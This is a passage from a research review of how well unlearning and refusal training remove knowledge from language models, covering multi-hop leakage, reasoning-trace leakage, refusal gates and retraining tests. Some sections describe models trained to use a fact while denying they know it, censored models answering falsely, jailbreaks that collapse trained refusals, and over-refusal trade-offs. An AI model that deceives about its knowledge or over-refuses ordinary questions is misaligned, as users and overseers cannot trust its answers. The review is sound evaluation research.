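*FaithUn* (Yang, Kim et al., 2025) had already found that existing unlearning methods do not reliably remove connected knowledge. Most tests of this kind use simple chains, but a chain is only one way to reach a fact indirectly. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang et al., 2026) uses questions that follow six patterns of reasoning, with facts from MQuAKE and the Harry Potter books. The examples below are adapted from those questions, except the one for Leibniz's law, which is only an illustration.

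| Reasoning path | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical syllogism | Follow a chain of facts | "In which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship?" (The missing link is France.) |
| Modus ponens | Apply a general rule to one case | "What is Harry Potter responsible for as a Quidditch Seeker?" |
| Leibniz's law | Carry a fact over to another name for the same thing | "Which Hogwarts house was Voldemort in?" (The forgotten fact is about Tom Riddle, his original name.) |
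| Conjunctive composition | Find what two things share | "What do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common?" (Both are owls.) |
| Disjunctive syllogism | Rule out the alternatives | "The Minister is Fudge or Scrimgeour. If it is not Scrimgeour, who is it?" |
| Modus tollens | Reason back from a consequence that does not hold | "Every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic, and X does not. What follows?" |

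GPT-4o wrote the questions from pairs or groups of facts, with instructions not to reveal the forgotten fact. Other language models then checked that each question could be split back into the original facts and had only one answer.

Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. None of the methods trains the model to refuse. The first three are gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. The fourth, task vectors, overtrains a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The fifth, PALU, evens out the probabilities of the most likely tokens at the points where a sensitive answer begins. The sixth, attention shifting, trains the model to attend less to important words in the forget set.

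For each path, they computed a forget quality from the model's accuracy before and after unlearning:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after / accuracy before)

As a percentage, it is 100 if the model loses every correct answer, 0 if its accuracy does not change, and negative if its accuracy rises.

The results varied widely between paths. In Llama, task vectors scored 63.5 on the standard chains but only 27.6 on modus tollens, and NPO scored 60.6 and 26.8. Gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors were especially ineffective on questions that require ruling out alternatives. NPO scored only 4.7 on these questions in the smaller Qwen model, so the model kept nearly all its correct answers.

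PALU and attention shifting had almost the opposite effect on Llama. They scored 78.6 and 71.0 on ruling out alternatives but −26.0 and −54.8 on modus ponens. The −54.8 means that accuracy rose by more than half, so the original model must have been getting over a third of those questions wrong.

Some routes to a fact probably survive because unlearning makes a particular answer to a particular kind of question less likely. A chain of reasoning that passes through France may end at "Europe", an answer the training never targeted. The model can also reach the fact from different wording, which may not trigger whatever change the training made. Qian and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly suppress direct retrieval of facts and leave the relations between them intact.

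The examples suggest a simpler explanation for some of the surviving answers: the model may not need the forgotten fact to answer correctly. When a question lists the alternatives, anyone who can rule out all but one can find the answer. The modus tollens example states all its premises, so a reader who had never heard of Dumbledore could conclude that X is not his student.

High forget quality can be misleading too. After attention shifting, Llama's forget quality was only 5.8 on direct questions, so it could still state nearly all the facts it was meant to forget. The training seems to have damaged its ability to handle questions that require ruling out alternatives, since its loss of 71.0 on them can hardly have come from forgetting those facts. General damage is also a concern with PALU, which halved Llama's score on a broad test of reasoning when applied to the MQuAKE facts.

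Qian and colleagues do not establish what caused the rises in accuracy, and at least two possible explanations do not require unlearning to have strengthened the target knowledge. One is extra training on retained material. Phi's probing accuracy rose on retained facts in *Breaking Chains*, and Choi and colleagues think this happened because the model was initially undertrained on the dataset. Something similar could have happened with attention shifting, which strengthens attention to important words in the retain set. Grading may also have contributed. Qian and colleagues told their automated judge to count a reply as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, so a model that became wordier or stopped hedging could score higher without knowing more.

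### Models that use what they deny

A language model can be trained to use a fact while denying that it knows it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 500 user questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that always assumed the user was one particular gender. Further examples taught the model to deny knowing the user's gender.

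To check that the model had learned the user's gender, the researchers gave it two-option questions whose right answer depended on that gender. The original model scored at about chance unless the prompt stated the gender. The fine-tuned model scored about as well as the original did with that information. A model can therefore deny knowing a fact and still use it. But this training rewarded both behaviors, whereas refusal training rewards only the refusal, so a model trained to refuse may not keep using the fact.

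*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) examined a less artificial case, open-weight models from Chinese companies, which often refuse questions about sensitive political subjects or answer them falsely. The models still state the facts occasionally, and they could accurately classify their own false answers. A simple lie detector built on this ability did almost as well as an uncensored model, so the censorship had largely left the ability to judge statements intact. This shows that a model can use knowledge in one task while withholding it in another, though the study did not test unlearning.

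### What remains in the reasoning trace

Reasoning models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Researchers can read the trace to check whether a model still uses a fact that it then declines to state. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) added reasoning traces to TOFU's questions about invented authors and trained a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on the resulting data.

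They then trained refusals in three ways. *Answer IDK* replaced only the final answer with "I don't know" and excluded the trace from the loss. *Direct IDK* replaced both the trace and the answer with "I don't know", so the model refused at once. *Reasoned IDK* replaced the trace with plausible reasoning that became increasingly uncertain and ended without an answer.

The table gives results for the smallest forget set, which covers 1% of the data, or two authors. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The forgetting scores rise as the model's text becomes less like the original answer or reasoning steps. Utility measures performance on everything else, and the average combines all three.

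| Where the model refuses | Forgetting in the answer | Forgetting in the trace | Utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the answer only (Answer IDK) | 0.9184 | 0.0816 | 0.6790 | 0.5597 |
| At once (Direct IDK) | 0.3433 | 0.4072 | 0.6949 | 0.4818 |
| After reasoning (Reasoned IDK) | 0.6750 | 0.5347 | 0.6037 | 0.6045 |

The model trained only on its answers looked almost perfectly unlearned when judged by those answers alone, but its reasoning traces had hardly changed, as one would expect from a loss that ignored them. It could reproduce much of the original reasoning about an author and then say that it did not know. With ten authors in the forget set, its score for forgetting in the trace was 0.0038, or practically zero.

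Reasoned IDK had the best average, although it hid the answers less well than Answer IDK and had the lowest utility of the three. Its lead over Answer IDK nearly vanished with ten authors (0.4758 against 0.4737). Yoon and colleagues suggest that reasoning towards uncertainty blocks the steps the model could use to reconstruct the answer. Direct IDK lacked this protection, and the forgotten answers scored higher again when the researchers forced the model to shorten or skip its reasoning trace.

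Results from gradient ascent partly support the idea that the answer depends on the trace. With two authors to forget, training against the trace alone produced an answer-forgetting score of 0.57, compared with 0.37 for training against the answer alone. With twenty authors, the order reversed, so disrupting the trace does not reliably remove the answer.

Even a model never trained on the invented authors would not get a perfect forgetting score. Before training on them, the model had a ROUGE score of 0.40 on questions about the largest forget set, compared with 0.74 afterwards.

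### From the trace to the weights

*Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tests whether a fact's presence in the trace proves that the weights still hold it, and whether the gap between trace and answer measures how much they hold. The audit used NPO rather than refusal training, but it applied the loss only to the final answer, as Answer IDK does.

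The researchers taught a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Qwen short biographies of 60 fictional authors. Each biography included a phrase unlikely to occur elsewhere. They also trained the model to restate the biography in its reasoning trace. After unlearning, they gave the model the first six tokens of each phrase and checked whether the whole phrase appeared in the trace or in the answer.

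After unlearning, the phrase appeared in 83% of traces but only 60% of answers, down from 100% of answers before. This suggests that the model retained the phrase but suppressed it in some answers.

The researchers then kept the weights fixed and replaced the model's trace with a short introductory sentence that did not contain the phrase. The share of answers with the phrase fell from 60% to 37%, and an empty trace lowered it to 20%. Changing only the text before the answer had shifted the result by as much as the original gap. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different random seed, the gap was +0.18 and the replacement instead raised the share to 100%. Because the score depends so heavily on the preceding text, it cannot by itself measure what the weights contain.

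A second model, based on Llama, produced a gap of −0.92, but only because of a formatting problem, not because its answers revealed far more than its traces. The model often left out the tag that marks the end of its reasoning, and the scoring program then counted the trace as empty and treated everything as the answer. NPO had not worked on this model at all, since every answer still contained the phrase.

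Li and colleagues conclude that the gap neither proves nor rules out retained knowledge. Training had taught the model to recite each biography in its trace, and the unlearning loss did not apply to that recitation. The model might therefore have been repeating a memorised template without being able to use the facts in it.

Their conclusion concerns the gap, but the phrases themselves are stronger evidence that the model retained the text. The prompt supplied only the first six tokens, so the rest of a distinctive phrase had to come from the weights. But reciting a sentence is a narrower capability than reasoning with what it says. The same caution applies to *R-TOFU*. Its traces show that a model can refuse in the answer and still produce the forgotten material elsewhere, but they do not show that the model would use this material to solve a new problem.

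### Three explanations of a correct structural answer

If a model refuses to discuss the prisoner's dilemma but correctly predicts what the two shops will charge, it may have kept the concept. The multi-hop results for Llama make this plausible.

The model may also have worked out the answer using general skill. The problem states all the earnings, so a model can find the better price without having heard of the prisoner's dilemma. A model can similarly deduce a forgotten fact from others it is allowed to keep. Qian and colleagues describe a stricter goal, called deep unlearning, that also aims to prevent this.

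Deleting every explicit statement of a fact may not be enough to prevent this. Cywiński and colleagues trained another model to give hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training data. When they asked the model to give hints about any word, it consistently chose the secret one, which it had inferred from the training hints alone.

Finally, the model may not have needed the concept to answer correctly. Before any unlearning, Choi and colleagues asked Llama which continent contains the home country of the sports team Castres Olympique. The model placed the French team in the United Kingdom but still gave the right answer, "Europe". Similarly, a model might predict low prices simply because texts about competing shops usually end in a price war.

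Changing the numbers in the shop problem would expose a guess of this kind. Suppose a shop that undercuts its rival now earns 500 instead of 900, and the rival earns 350 instead of 100. The shops still earn 600 each if both charge the high price and 300 each if both charge the low one. The high price is now better whatever the rival does, because it earns 600 rather than 500 if the rival charges the high price and 350 rather than 300 if the rival charges the low one. A model that still predicts low prices was not using the earnings.

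A model that passes this test could have kept the concept or derived the answer afresh. Its reasoning trace may not show which, since a model could write out the same comparison of earnings in both cases. The best way to tell is to give the same problems to a reference model that was never trained on the concept. The multi-hop studies instead compared their unlearned models with the originals, which had learned the Wikidata and Harry Potter facts used in the tests before the experiments began.

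## Why does refusal weaken as questions move away from the training examples?

The refusal loss covers only the questions in its training set. Refusal spreads to other questions only as far as the model generalises it, and the retain term limits that spread by rewarding ordinary answers elsewhere. Many questions fall between the refusal examples and the retain examples. They can differ from the refusal examples in wording, specificity or the kind of answer they call for, and they can leave out the target's name.

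These changes may affect refusal to different degrees, because a model can refuse for several reasons, such as being trained to refuse when a name appears, judging a request unsafe or judging that it does not know the answer. If none of these leads to a refusal, the model answers with whatever its weights still support. The table applies this to a model trained to refuse questions about the prisoner's dilemma. The third example in the table, an arms race, is a common illustration of the dilemma.

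| What changes | Example | What could still trigger a refusal | If nothing does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Give me the gist of the prisoner's dilemma." | The trained response to the name | The model explains the dilemma |
| Answer format | "In the prisoner's dilemma, each suspect does better by ____." | The trained response to the name, if the format leaves room for it | The model fills in the blank |
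| Position in a hierarchy of concepts | "Why do two rival countries both keep buying weapons?" | A learned link between arms races and the dilemma, or a safety refusal prompted by the weapons | The model explains arms races |
| Absence of the name | The two shops and their possible earnings | A judgement that it does not know, which is unlikely because the problem states every figure | The model compares the earnings |

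### A refusal gate with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how a gate could produce this weakening. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration. Let s be a question's similarity to the training questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the probability of refusal be

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20(s − 0.6)))

The model refuses half the time when the similarity is 0.6, and the factor of 20 makes the refusal probability change steeply around that point. Suppose the model still has the capability and is right 90% of the time when it answers, whatever the similarity. The share of correct answers is then 0.9 × (1 − g(s)). The last column of the table shows a model with the same gate that has lost the capability and, like a never-trained model, is right only 20% of the time when it answers.

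| Question | Similarity | Probability of refusal | Correct if only suppressed | Correct if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close paraphrase | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Looser paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.993 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Description without the name | 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Pricing problem | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

A developer who tested only paraphrases would see almost no correct answers from either model. The suppressed model goes from under 1% correct in the second row to 45% in the third, so a test can stop just short of the distance at which refusal weakens. The removed model also gets more answers right as the questions become more distant, because it refuses less often, so a rise in correct answers is not enough to show suppression. The two models differ in their accuracy on the questions they don't refuse, which removal lowers at every distance and suppression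 leaves unchanged.

### Different wording

Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) built a literal refusal gate in *CURaTE*. A separate embedding model turns sentences into lists of numbers, and the system stores one list for each question it should refuse. It compares every incoming prompt with the stored questions by cosine similarity and returns a stock refusal if the highest similarity reaches a set threshold. Otherwise the language model answers as usual. The language model's weights never change, so it keeps all its knowledge by design.

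Measuring similarity is the difficult part. Bae and colleagues had a language model write a paraphrase of each ordinary question, along with a look-alike that shared much of its wording or structure but had a different meaning. They trained the embedding model to place each question close to its paraphrase and far from its look-alike. They also used paraphrases for the final test, since a gate with a similarity threshold of 1 would catch every exact repeat.

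Similar wording is a poor guide to similar meaning. A question about a prisoner's legal troubles may share words with the forget set but has nothing to do with the prisoner's dilemma. Similar meaning is also different from shared logic. Bae and colleagues defined a paraphrase as a question that should get the same response, so even their training would do little to make the embedding model place the two-shop problem near "What is the prisoner's dilemma?", which has a different answer.

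Refusal training has no separate measure of how similar a question is to the training examples, so the model has to learn one from those examples and may rely on an unexpected cue. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an example from outside unlearning. Half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left the instruction out of all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero, so the question alone was not enough to produce a refusal.

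*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on all 15 paraphrases of a question, both alone and after three unrelated questions with their answers. Compared with asking a single question, this test raised measured accuracy on forgotten facts by up to 43% for the unlearned models and by 31% for the original Llama-3.2-3B, which had no refusals to get around. More attempts give any model more chances to answer correctly at least once, so most of the increase in the unlearned models may be unrelated to unlearning.

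JensUn, the method proposed in the same paper, is a form of refusal training that held up under the same test. It trains the model to reply "No idea", repeated to match the length of the original answer, and replaces the usual loss with a bounded one. The model scored 0% on the forgotten facts, even though a correct answer to any one variant would have counted as remembering the fact. So refusal does not have to weaken when the wording changes. The paraphrases may all have stayed on the part of the gate's curve where refusal is nearly certain. Both models in the calculation would score close to zero there, so this result alone cannot show which of them JensUn produces.

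### A different answer format

Changing a question's format can weaken refusal more than changing its words. Jin and colleagues tested the same people with direct questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences, and rejection tuning had far less effect on the fill-in-the-blank sentences. If refusal depended only on which person was named, the tuning would have affected both formats about equally.

Other unlearning methods can also depend on the format of the question. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ERUF, a method that finds a direction in the activations that distinguishes prompts about one person from prompts about others. ERUF weakens the activations along that direction, then trains the model to behave the same way without the intervention. The prompts used to find the direction ask about a person in five ways, none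 of which is a fill-in-the-blank sentence. On Llama-3.1-8B, with four pop stars as targets, the average score fell by about half on ordinary questions, from 0.742 to 0.362, but by only about a quarter on fill-in-the-blank sentences, from 0.788 to 0.601. The gap appeared for all four people, though that is a small sample.

Such a gap in a refusal-trained model has two possible explanations. The detector may respond less strongly to an unfinished statement than to a question, so the format lowers s. Or the detector may respond just as strongly, but the format may displace the refusal, as a required letter did in the chat models that Epifantsev and colleagues tested.

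The explanations suggest different remedies. If the detector is the problem, adding fill-in-the-blank sentences to the training data should extend the refusal to them. If the required format is the problem, the model must also learn to break every format in which someone might request the fact.

### Broader and narrower concepts

A developer who wants a model to stop discussing rivers presumably wants it to refuse questions about the Nile but still answer questions about oceans. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2025) tested for both behaviors with a benchmark called SELECT. The benchmark uses 394 harmless concepts from YAGO, a knowledge graph that records which things are instances or subtypes of others. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote 20 questions for training or examples and 30 for testing.

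The benchmark measures three rates for each target concept, such as rivers. The abstention rate is the share of questions about the target that the model refuses. Generalization is the share of questions about the target's descendants, such as the Nile, that it refuses. Specificity is the share of questions about the target's ancestors and siblings, such as bodies of water and oceans, that it does not refuse. The concepts are harmless so that existing safety training does not affect the result.

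Vasisht and colleagues compared five ways of making a model refuse. Zero-shot prompting gives the model only an instruction, and few-shot prompting adds six worked examples with reasoning. Activation steering adds a refusal direction to the model's activations when their similarity to a direction for the concept passes a threshold. Supervised fine-tuning is ordinary refusal training, with normal answers to other questions as a retain set. The fifth method follows fine-tuning with DPO. The results below are percentages for Llama 3.1 8B.

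| Technique | Refuses the target | Refuses descendants | Answers ancestors and siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 97.4 | 72.6 | 78.5 |
| Few-shot prompting | 97.0 | 83.8 | 68.6 |
| Activation steering | 97.6 | 69.0 | 79.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.2 | 76.3 | 69.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 70.2 | 67.4 | 75.5 |

Averaged over the models, refusal was 21 to 26 points lower for descendants than for the target under prompting and steering, but only 7 points lower under supervised fine-tuning. In Llama, refusal under prompting and steering also fell by 20% to 60% as descendants went from one step below the target to five. The fine-tuned models refused distant descendants about as often as near ones, or more often.

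The decline in refusals under steering is expected, because steering was built as a gate. Refusals stayed steady after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning data included 20 questions about descendants as well as 20 about the target itself. The descendants were therefore not really far from the training examples, so the steady refusals are not strong evidence against the idea that trained refusals fade with distance. The prompts and the steering method also used some questions about descendants, though fewer. The comparison shows that refusal training can cover a whole branch of a hierarchy when its examples come from that branch, but not how far the refusal would have spread from questions about the target alone.

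Models sometimes did not know that a descendant belonged under the target, but this could explain only about 35% of their failures to refuse. Vasisht and colleagues tested this by asking each model whether one concept was an instance, subtype or category of the other. In most of the failures, the model classified the relationship correctly but still answered the question. For example, a model trained or instructed to refuse questions about rivers could identify the Nile as a river and still answer a question about it.

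The tests also covered combinations of concepts, such as consuming alcoholic drinks in parks. The fine-tuned models refused about 83% of questions about the target combination but about 90% of questions about its descendants. If refusal depended only on similarity to the target, the target should have had the higher rate. The training data included descendants, which may partly explain the difference, and a narrower combination may also be easier to recognise.

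SELECT measures only whether a model refuses, and does not check whether its answers are correct when it responds. It can therefore show how far refusal extends beyond the training examples, but not how well the model can answer the questions it no longer refuses.

### Questions without the name

In *ShadowBench* (2026), Maharjan and Liu measured accuracy on questions that leave out the target's name, but they tested unlearning methods that do not train refusals. Each question gives one fact about a person or product, referred to only as "the subject", and the model must choose another fact about the subject from several options. The methods were gradient ascent, NPO and gradient difference, which adds a retain loss to gradient ascent. The main target was Elon Musk, and Maharjan and Liu kept only questions that the original model had answered correctly by identifying him.

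NPO lowered the reasoning model Qwen3-8B's ROUGE score on direct questions about Musk from 0.311 to 0.112. The model still chose the right option in 65% of the questions that left out his name, and its reasoning trace named him in 92% of them. Gradient ascent and gradient difference gave similar results, but these are less informative because the score on direct questions had hardly fallen, to 0.272 and 0.282. After unlearning, Llama-3-8B got only 35% to 40% of the questions without his name right, but this looks more like general damage than successful forgetting, because it also lost about half or more of its accuracy on people and companies it was meant to retain.

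The reasoning traces show that a model can supply the name itself halfway through its reasoning, even when the question doesn't include it. If a refusal gate depends on the name, a refusal could then begin in the middle of a reply to a question that seemed far from the training examples. These experiments cannot show whether this happens, because none of the models had learned to refuse.

Maharjan and Liu also asked Qwen to solve 50 of these questions without mentioning the subject's name in its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. The name evidently helped, though the extra instruction may have interfered with the reasoning. For less famous targets, the unlearned Qwen never wrote the name and still got 60% to 90% of the questions right, so a filter that searched the trace for the name would have missed these answers.

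The same study gives a reason to change the worked example. Even models that had not been through unlearning did worse when the name was missing. On questions about less well-known entertainers, GPT-5.4 lost about 21 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 17. The accuracy behind the gate does not stay at 0.9, then, but itself depends on the question. If a(s) is the original model's accuracy at similarity s, a better formula for a suppressed model is

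correct answers = a(s) × (1 − g(s))

If the original model solves 70% of unnamed questions, a suppressed model that also solves 70% shows no loss of capability. Comparing its score with the original model's 90% on named questions would wrongly suggest that it had lost some capability.

ERUF targets the activations, but its effect can still shrink as the name becomes harder to find. Mahmood and colleagues measured how often Llama-3.1-8B revealed information about the forgotten people. The last column below gives the relative reduction in that rate.

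| Type of prompt | Original model | After ERUF | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a profile | 77% | 13% | 83% |
| Alias only | 89% | 22% | 75% |
| Description only | 70% | 21% | 70% |
| Name masked | 40% | 22% | 46% |

After unlearning with ERUF, the scores for aliases, descriptions and masked names were similar, but the original model already revealed much less when the name was masked, so ERUF reduced disclosure less on those prompts. ERUF has a gate much like the one in the worked example, a sigmoid that depends on how strongly the activations align with the direction for a person. A description can produce that alignment without the name, which may explain why ERUF has any effect on such prompts.

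### From direct claims to masked ones

Some unlearning targets have no single name. In *Between Suppression and Collapse*, Makovska and Fletcher (2026) tried to make models stop endorsing two political narratives, that NATO expansion caused Russia's war against Ukraine and that the United States exploits Taiwan and is likely to abandon it. Their test, LENS, uses prompts at four levels, L0 to L3. They trained models with versions of gradient ascent and NPO, using only answers to the most direct prompts as the forget set.

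The percentages show how far the number of endorsing answers fell after unlearning, pooled over four models and several languages.

| Level | What the prompt does | NATO narrative | Taiwan narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, direct | Asks why the claim is true | 74% | 77% |
| L1, attributed | Says that commentators make the claim and asks for their logic | 66% | 68% |
| L2, contrastive | Asks for a comparison with a competing explanation | 70% | 58% |
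| L3, masked | Replaces the countries and alliances with letters | Scored separately | Scored separately |

Most of the effect carried over to the attributed and contrastive prompts. The decline for the Taiwan narrative was steady, but the NATO narrative recovered slightly at the contrastive level, so the levels do not form a simple scale of distance from the training examples. Some of the reduction came from broken or repetitive answers, which made up as much as 14% of the output at one level. The study also counts a refusal as a failure because its goal was to change the explanation a model gives. It is therefore evidence about how unlearning spreads, but it provides little evidence about how a trained refusal would spread.

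Makovska and Fletcher scored the masked level separately because a correct abstract answer does not endorse the narrative. For example, if a prompt says that alliance A expands near B and that B then attacks C, a model can describe the causal frame from the prompt alone, without connecting it to NATO or Russia. They therefore counted a masked answer as a return of the narrative only if it repeated the causal claim and named the real countries and alliances. Such answers were rare, rising from 0 to 43 out of 27,720 for the NATO narrative and from 40 to 68 for the Taiwan narrative.

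Their rule suits a narrative about particular countries but not a general concept. If a model named the prisoner's dilemma while solving the problem of the two shops, that would be good evidence that it had kept the concept. If it solved the problem without using the name, the rule would not count the concept as having returned, even though the ability to solve such problems is the capability in question. A test for a concept therefore has to count abstract answers and compare them with a never-trained model's.

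### Reach and over-refusal

A developer can widen the gate to cover more distant questions. In the worked example, lowering the midpoint from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces correct answers to the description without a name from 45% to about 2%. But suppose a question about the stag hunt, another game about cooperation, has a similarity of 0.5. The same change raises the refusal rate for this harmless question from 12% to 88%. The model still answers the pricing problem, which has a similarity of 0.3, correctly 79% of the time. Lowering the midpoint far enough to block that problem would also block nearly every question closer to the target, including the one about the stag hunt.

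SELECT shows a similar trade-off. With few-shot examples, Gemma 2 2B refused 98% of questions about descendants but answered only 23% of those about ancestors and siblings. With a plain instruction, it answered 98% of these neighbouring questions but refused only 6% of those about descendants. Supervised fine-tuning was the most balanced method on single concepts, but it still wrongly refused about three in ten neighbouring questions on average. On combinations of concepts, it wrongly refused more than half of them.

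ERUF has a similar difficulty. Mahmood and colleagues found that it could also suppress answers about musicians it was not meant to target. Musicians resemble one another in the model's activations as well as in text. Yuan and colleagues had seen refusals spread from authors the model was meant to forget to authors it was meant to retain, possibly for the same reason.

A better measure of similarity could ease the trade-off. If a model placed the shop problem closer to the prisoner's dilemma than it placed the stag hunt, a single threshold could separate the two. Methods that widen refusal try to make such distinctions, or to act on the concept itself. But the logic of the prisoner's dilemma also applies to many ordinary questions about prices, fishing quotas and shared housework, so a measure based on that logic would make the model refuse those questions too and become much less useful.

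### More than one gate

A single gate can explain why models still refuse some paraphrases, why steering fades in SELECT, and why models correctly answer questions that don't include a name. It cannot easily explain why models respond differently to a question and a fill-in-the-blank prompt about the same person, or why some fine-tuned models refuse narrower subjects more often than the target.

Vasisht and colleagues also found that techniques differ in which concepts they make a model refuse. Results from the two kinds of prompting were fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.67, as were results from the two kinds of fine-tuning, at 0.61. Most other pairs of techniques had correlations below 0.5. If every technique relied on the same internal measure of similarity, the same concepts should have been easy or hard for all of them. How often a concept appeared in a large sample of training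 text did not explain the pattern either, except in fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B.

Several channels can act on the same question. If they were independent, the probability of refusal would be

1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂) …

where each g is the probability that one channel produces a refusal. Take the question about two countries buying weapons, and suppose, again with invented numbers, that the trained refusal for the prisoner's dilemma has a probability of 0.05 and an ordinary safety refusal a probability of 0.8. The model refuses 81% of the time. A developer could easily take this as proof that the unlearning had reached arms races, when the original model would have refused almost as often. The channels are unlikely to be fully independent, because different types of refusal share some machinery inside a model, but the original model's refusal rate would expose the mistake.

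A trained refusal can also fail on questions about the very concept it was trained to refuse. When Vasisht and colleagues used ten known jailbreaks to ask the fine-tuned Llama about 30 concepts and took the worst result, its refusal rate fell from about 80% to 0.3%. The subject of the questions had not changed, so distance from the concept cannot explain the drop. A developer who tests only how refusal weakens across subjects would miss this failure.

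## Is the refused knowledge still in the weights?

If refusal training only teaches a model when to decline, the answers are still in the weights. Nobody can confirm this from the refusals alone, so researchers have looked for other evidence. Some retrain a model on part of the forgotten material and check whether the rest comes back. Others examine the model's internal components or restore them to an earlier state, and some change how they ask or score the questions. Shankar and colleagues concluded in 2026 that the field could not yet certify that any deployed unlearning had removed knowledge rather than concealed it. Most of the evidence comes from methods that do not train refusals, so how much applies to refusal training has to be judged study by study.

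### Retraining on other facts

If an unlearned model is retrained on the facts it was meant to forget and then states them correctly, it may have had them all along or just learned them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this ambiguity by retraining on some of those facts and testing the model on others.

They began with a strict definition of removal. Take a question that is practically impossible to answer by guesswork, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the information only if

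I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If it is zero, the unlearned weights would look the same whichever year was correct, apart from chance variation in training. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, but a successful recovery sets a lower limit on it. When two answers are equally likely, a full answer is worth one bit. Someone who uses the weights to get 90% of such questions right has extracted at least 0.53 bits per question, while someone who gets 50% right may have extracted nothing. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a better one might have worked.

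Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts, then split the set at random into T, for retraining, and V, for testing. The facts in T must not help anyone guess those in V. Otherwise, retraining on T could raise the score on V by teaching the model something new, and the result would be as ambiguous as before. When the facts are independent, a higher score on V has to come from knowledge the model already had. Retraining makes the facts in T easier for the model to recall, and those in V become easier to recall too because the same unlearning had suppressed both.

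Three of the four datasets tested knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. One covered the years of twentieth-century events. Another used MMLU questions, grouped into subjects with little in common. The third was WMDP without the questions that tested skills or relied on the same information. Each test used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for evaluation. The unlearning material was ordinary prose and the test was multiple choice, so a method could not succeed just by making the model worse at one format.

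The main experiments applied three methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. None of them trains refusals. Deeb and Roger measured recovery as

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% when the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained material during unlearning. This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, 88% recovery means a score of about 70%. Guessing alone would score 25%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the recovery rate to about 83%.

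Deeb and Roger took this to mean that the methods worked more like refusal training than like removal. They assumed, without testing it, that refusal training hides knowledge. Their design would be well suited to testing this, because retraining on T rewards a model for answering the kind of question it had learned to refuse. If the same learned refusal covers both sets, the model should start answering the questions in V too. If it did, but got no more of them right than a never-trained model, that would be good evidence that refusal training had removed the knowledge.

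Some critics thought the test might be too severe. If everything about Harry Potter were removed from a model, the gap might have a recognisable shape that let the model work out the missing facts after a little retraining. But by the definition above, such a gap still contains information about those facts, and someone trying to misuse the model could exploit it too. The test could also be too lenient. If a developer hid facts behind a password and made the model resist fine-tuning, retraining would recover nothing even though the facts were still there.

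The method does not work as it stands for a skill such as solving the prisoner's dilemma, because even a model never trained on the dilemma would get better at some pricing problems after practice on others. A fair comparison would need to include such a model and give it the same practice.

### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

The fourth dataset paired random names with random birth years. No model could have seen these pairs, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to the model by fine-tuning. Their first version mistakenly gave some names more than one birth year, and retraining on it seemed to recover the unlearned years, as it had with the other datasets. When they corrected the mistake and repeated the experiment, retraining recovered nothing. This suggests that unlearning had removed the birth years, at least as far as this test could detect.

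A test unable to detect hidden facts could have given the same result, but another experiment makes that less likely. The researchers trained birthdays into one set of layers, then applied gradient ascent only to other layers, which left the stored facts untouched. This time retraining brought the birthdays back, so the test could detect hidden facts of this kind.

It is uncertain why the birthdays were easier to remove. Pretraining facts appear in many contexts, while a short round of fine-tuning may store a fact in a shallow way that further training easily reverses. Another possible reason is that the model memorised each birthday separately, since random birthdays are unrelated to one another. This could make them easier to erase and could also stop retraining on some from recovering others. But the exact years of historical events are also largely unrelated, and retraining recovered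 those. With only one dataset of invented facts, it is hard to say how general the difference is.

The difference matters for refusal training because many studies that test it use TOFU, whose invented facts enter the model through fine-tuning. Results on TOFU may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for something learned in pretraining, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Refusal training might even erase facts about an invented author by accident, because any further training can disturb what the model has only just learned.

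### Invented authors under changed questions

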